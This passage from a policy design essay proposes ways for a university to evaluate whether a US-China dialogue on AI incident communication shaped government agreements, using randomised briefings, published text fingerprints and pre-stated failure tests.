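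Suppose people who attended the dialogue reported four incidents on average before it and seven afterwards, while those who stayed at home went from four to six because a real incident was in the news. The dialogue could then explain only one of the three extra incidents, and even that is doubtful. If the changes in people's answers have a standard deviation of two incidents, chance alone could easily produce a difference of about 1.1 between groups of 24. Chinese participants may also give official answers if they expect officials to see them, so the university should store the questionnaires outside both countries under code numbers.

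**Dating the proposals.** The participants write eight short proposals. The university publishes a digital fingerprint of each, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the text. Anyone who sees the proposal later can repeat the calculation to confirm that nobody has changed a word since the fingerprint was published. Each proposal should include a harmless detail that negotiators would be unlikely to choose on their own, such as a 36-hour deadline for reporting instead of a 24-hour one. Regular test calls would be a poor choice because others have already argued for routine contact. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), for example, calls for "a habit of talking".

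**Naming the officials.** After each briefing, participants record the official's name and office, the date and the document they handed over. The offices should include CAISI and the Treasury in Washington, and the internet regulator, foreign ministry and commerce ministry in Beijing. For six months, participants brief officials on only four of the eight proposals, again chosen by lot. If the governments adopt three of the eight in that time, the probability that all three would be among the four by luck is 4 in 56, or about 7 per cent. Delaying good advice can do harm, so urgent proposals should stay out of the draw. Some officials will refuse to meet if their names might become public, so the university could seal the names for ten years and publish only the number of briefings at each office.

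**Comparing official texts.** Starting with the September agreement, reviewers should compare official texts in both languages, without knowing which proposals came from the dialogue. The two versions of that agreement differ. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, the White House text schedules another exchange "by November 2026", which would allow an earlier meeting, while the Chinese text says "in November 2026". Reviewers should also rule out older sources for each proposal. EconoTimes reports that Bessent had already said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, so that idea could not be credited to the dialogue. The governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports, and officials might copy those procedures instead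 of drawing on the dialogue.

**Stating what would count as failure.** Before the first meeting, the university publishes these tests:

- Delivery fails if, by the end of 2028, participants have not briefed at least two offices in each capital that help to run the channel.
- Persuasion fails if the views of people who attended change no more than chance could explain, compared with those who stayed at home.
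- Adoption fails if no distinctive detail from the proposals appears in an official text or a joint exercise by the end of 2029.
- The university stops the dialogue if a participant reveals restricted information, or if either government mistakes a proposal for the other's official position.

The university also asks independent forecasters how likely the governments would be to define an "incident" by the end of 2029 without the dialogue. A definition will be weak evidence that the dialogue mattered if the forecast is 80 per cent and stronger evidence if it is 10 per cent, especially if an official who had no part in the meetings confirms where the wording came from.

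A dialogue that worked could still count as a failure under these rules, because the governments might adopt its proposals in procedures they never publish. Historians could then use the sealed list of briefings to identify whose files to request.
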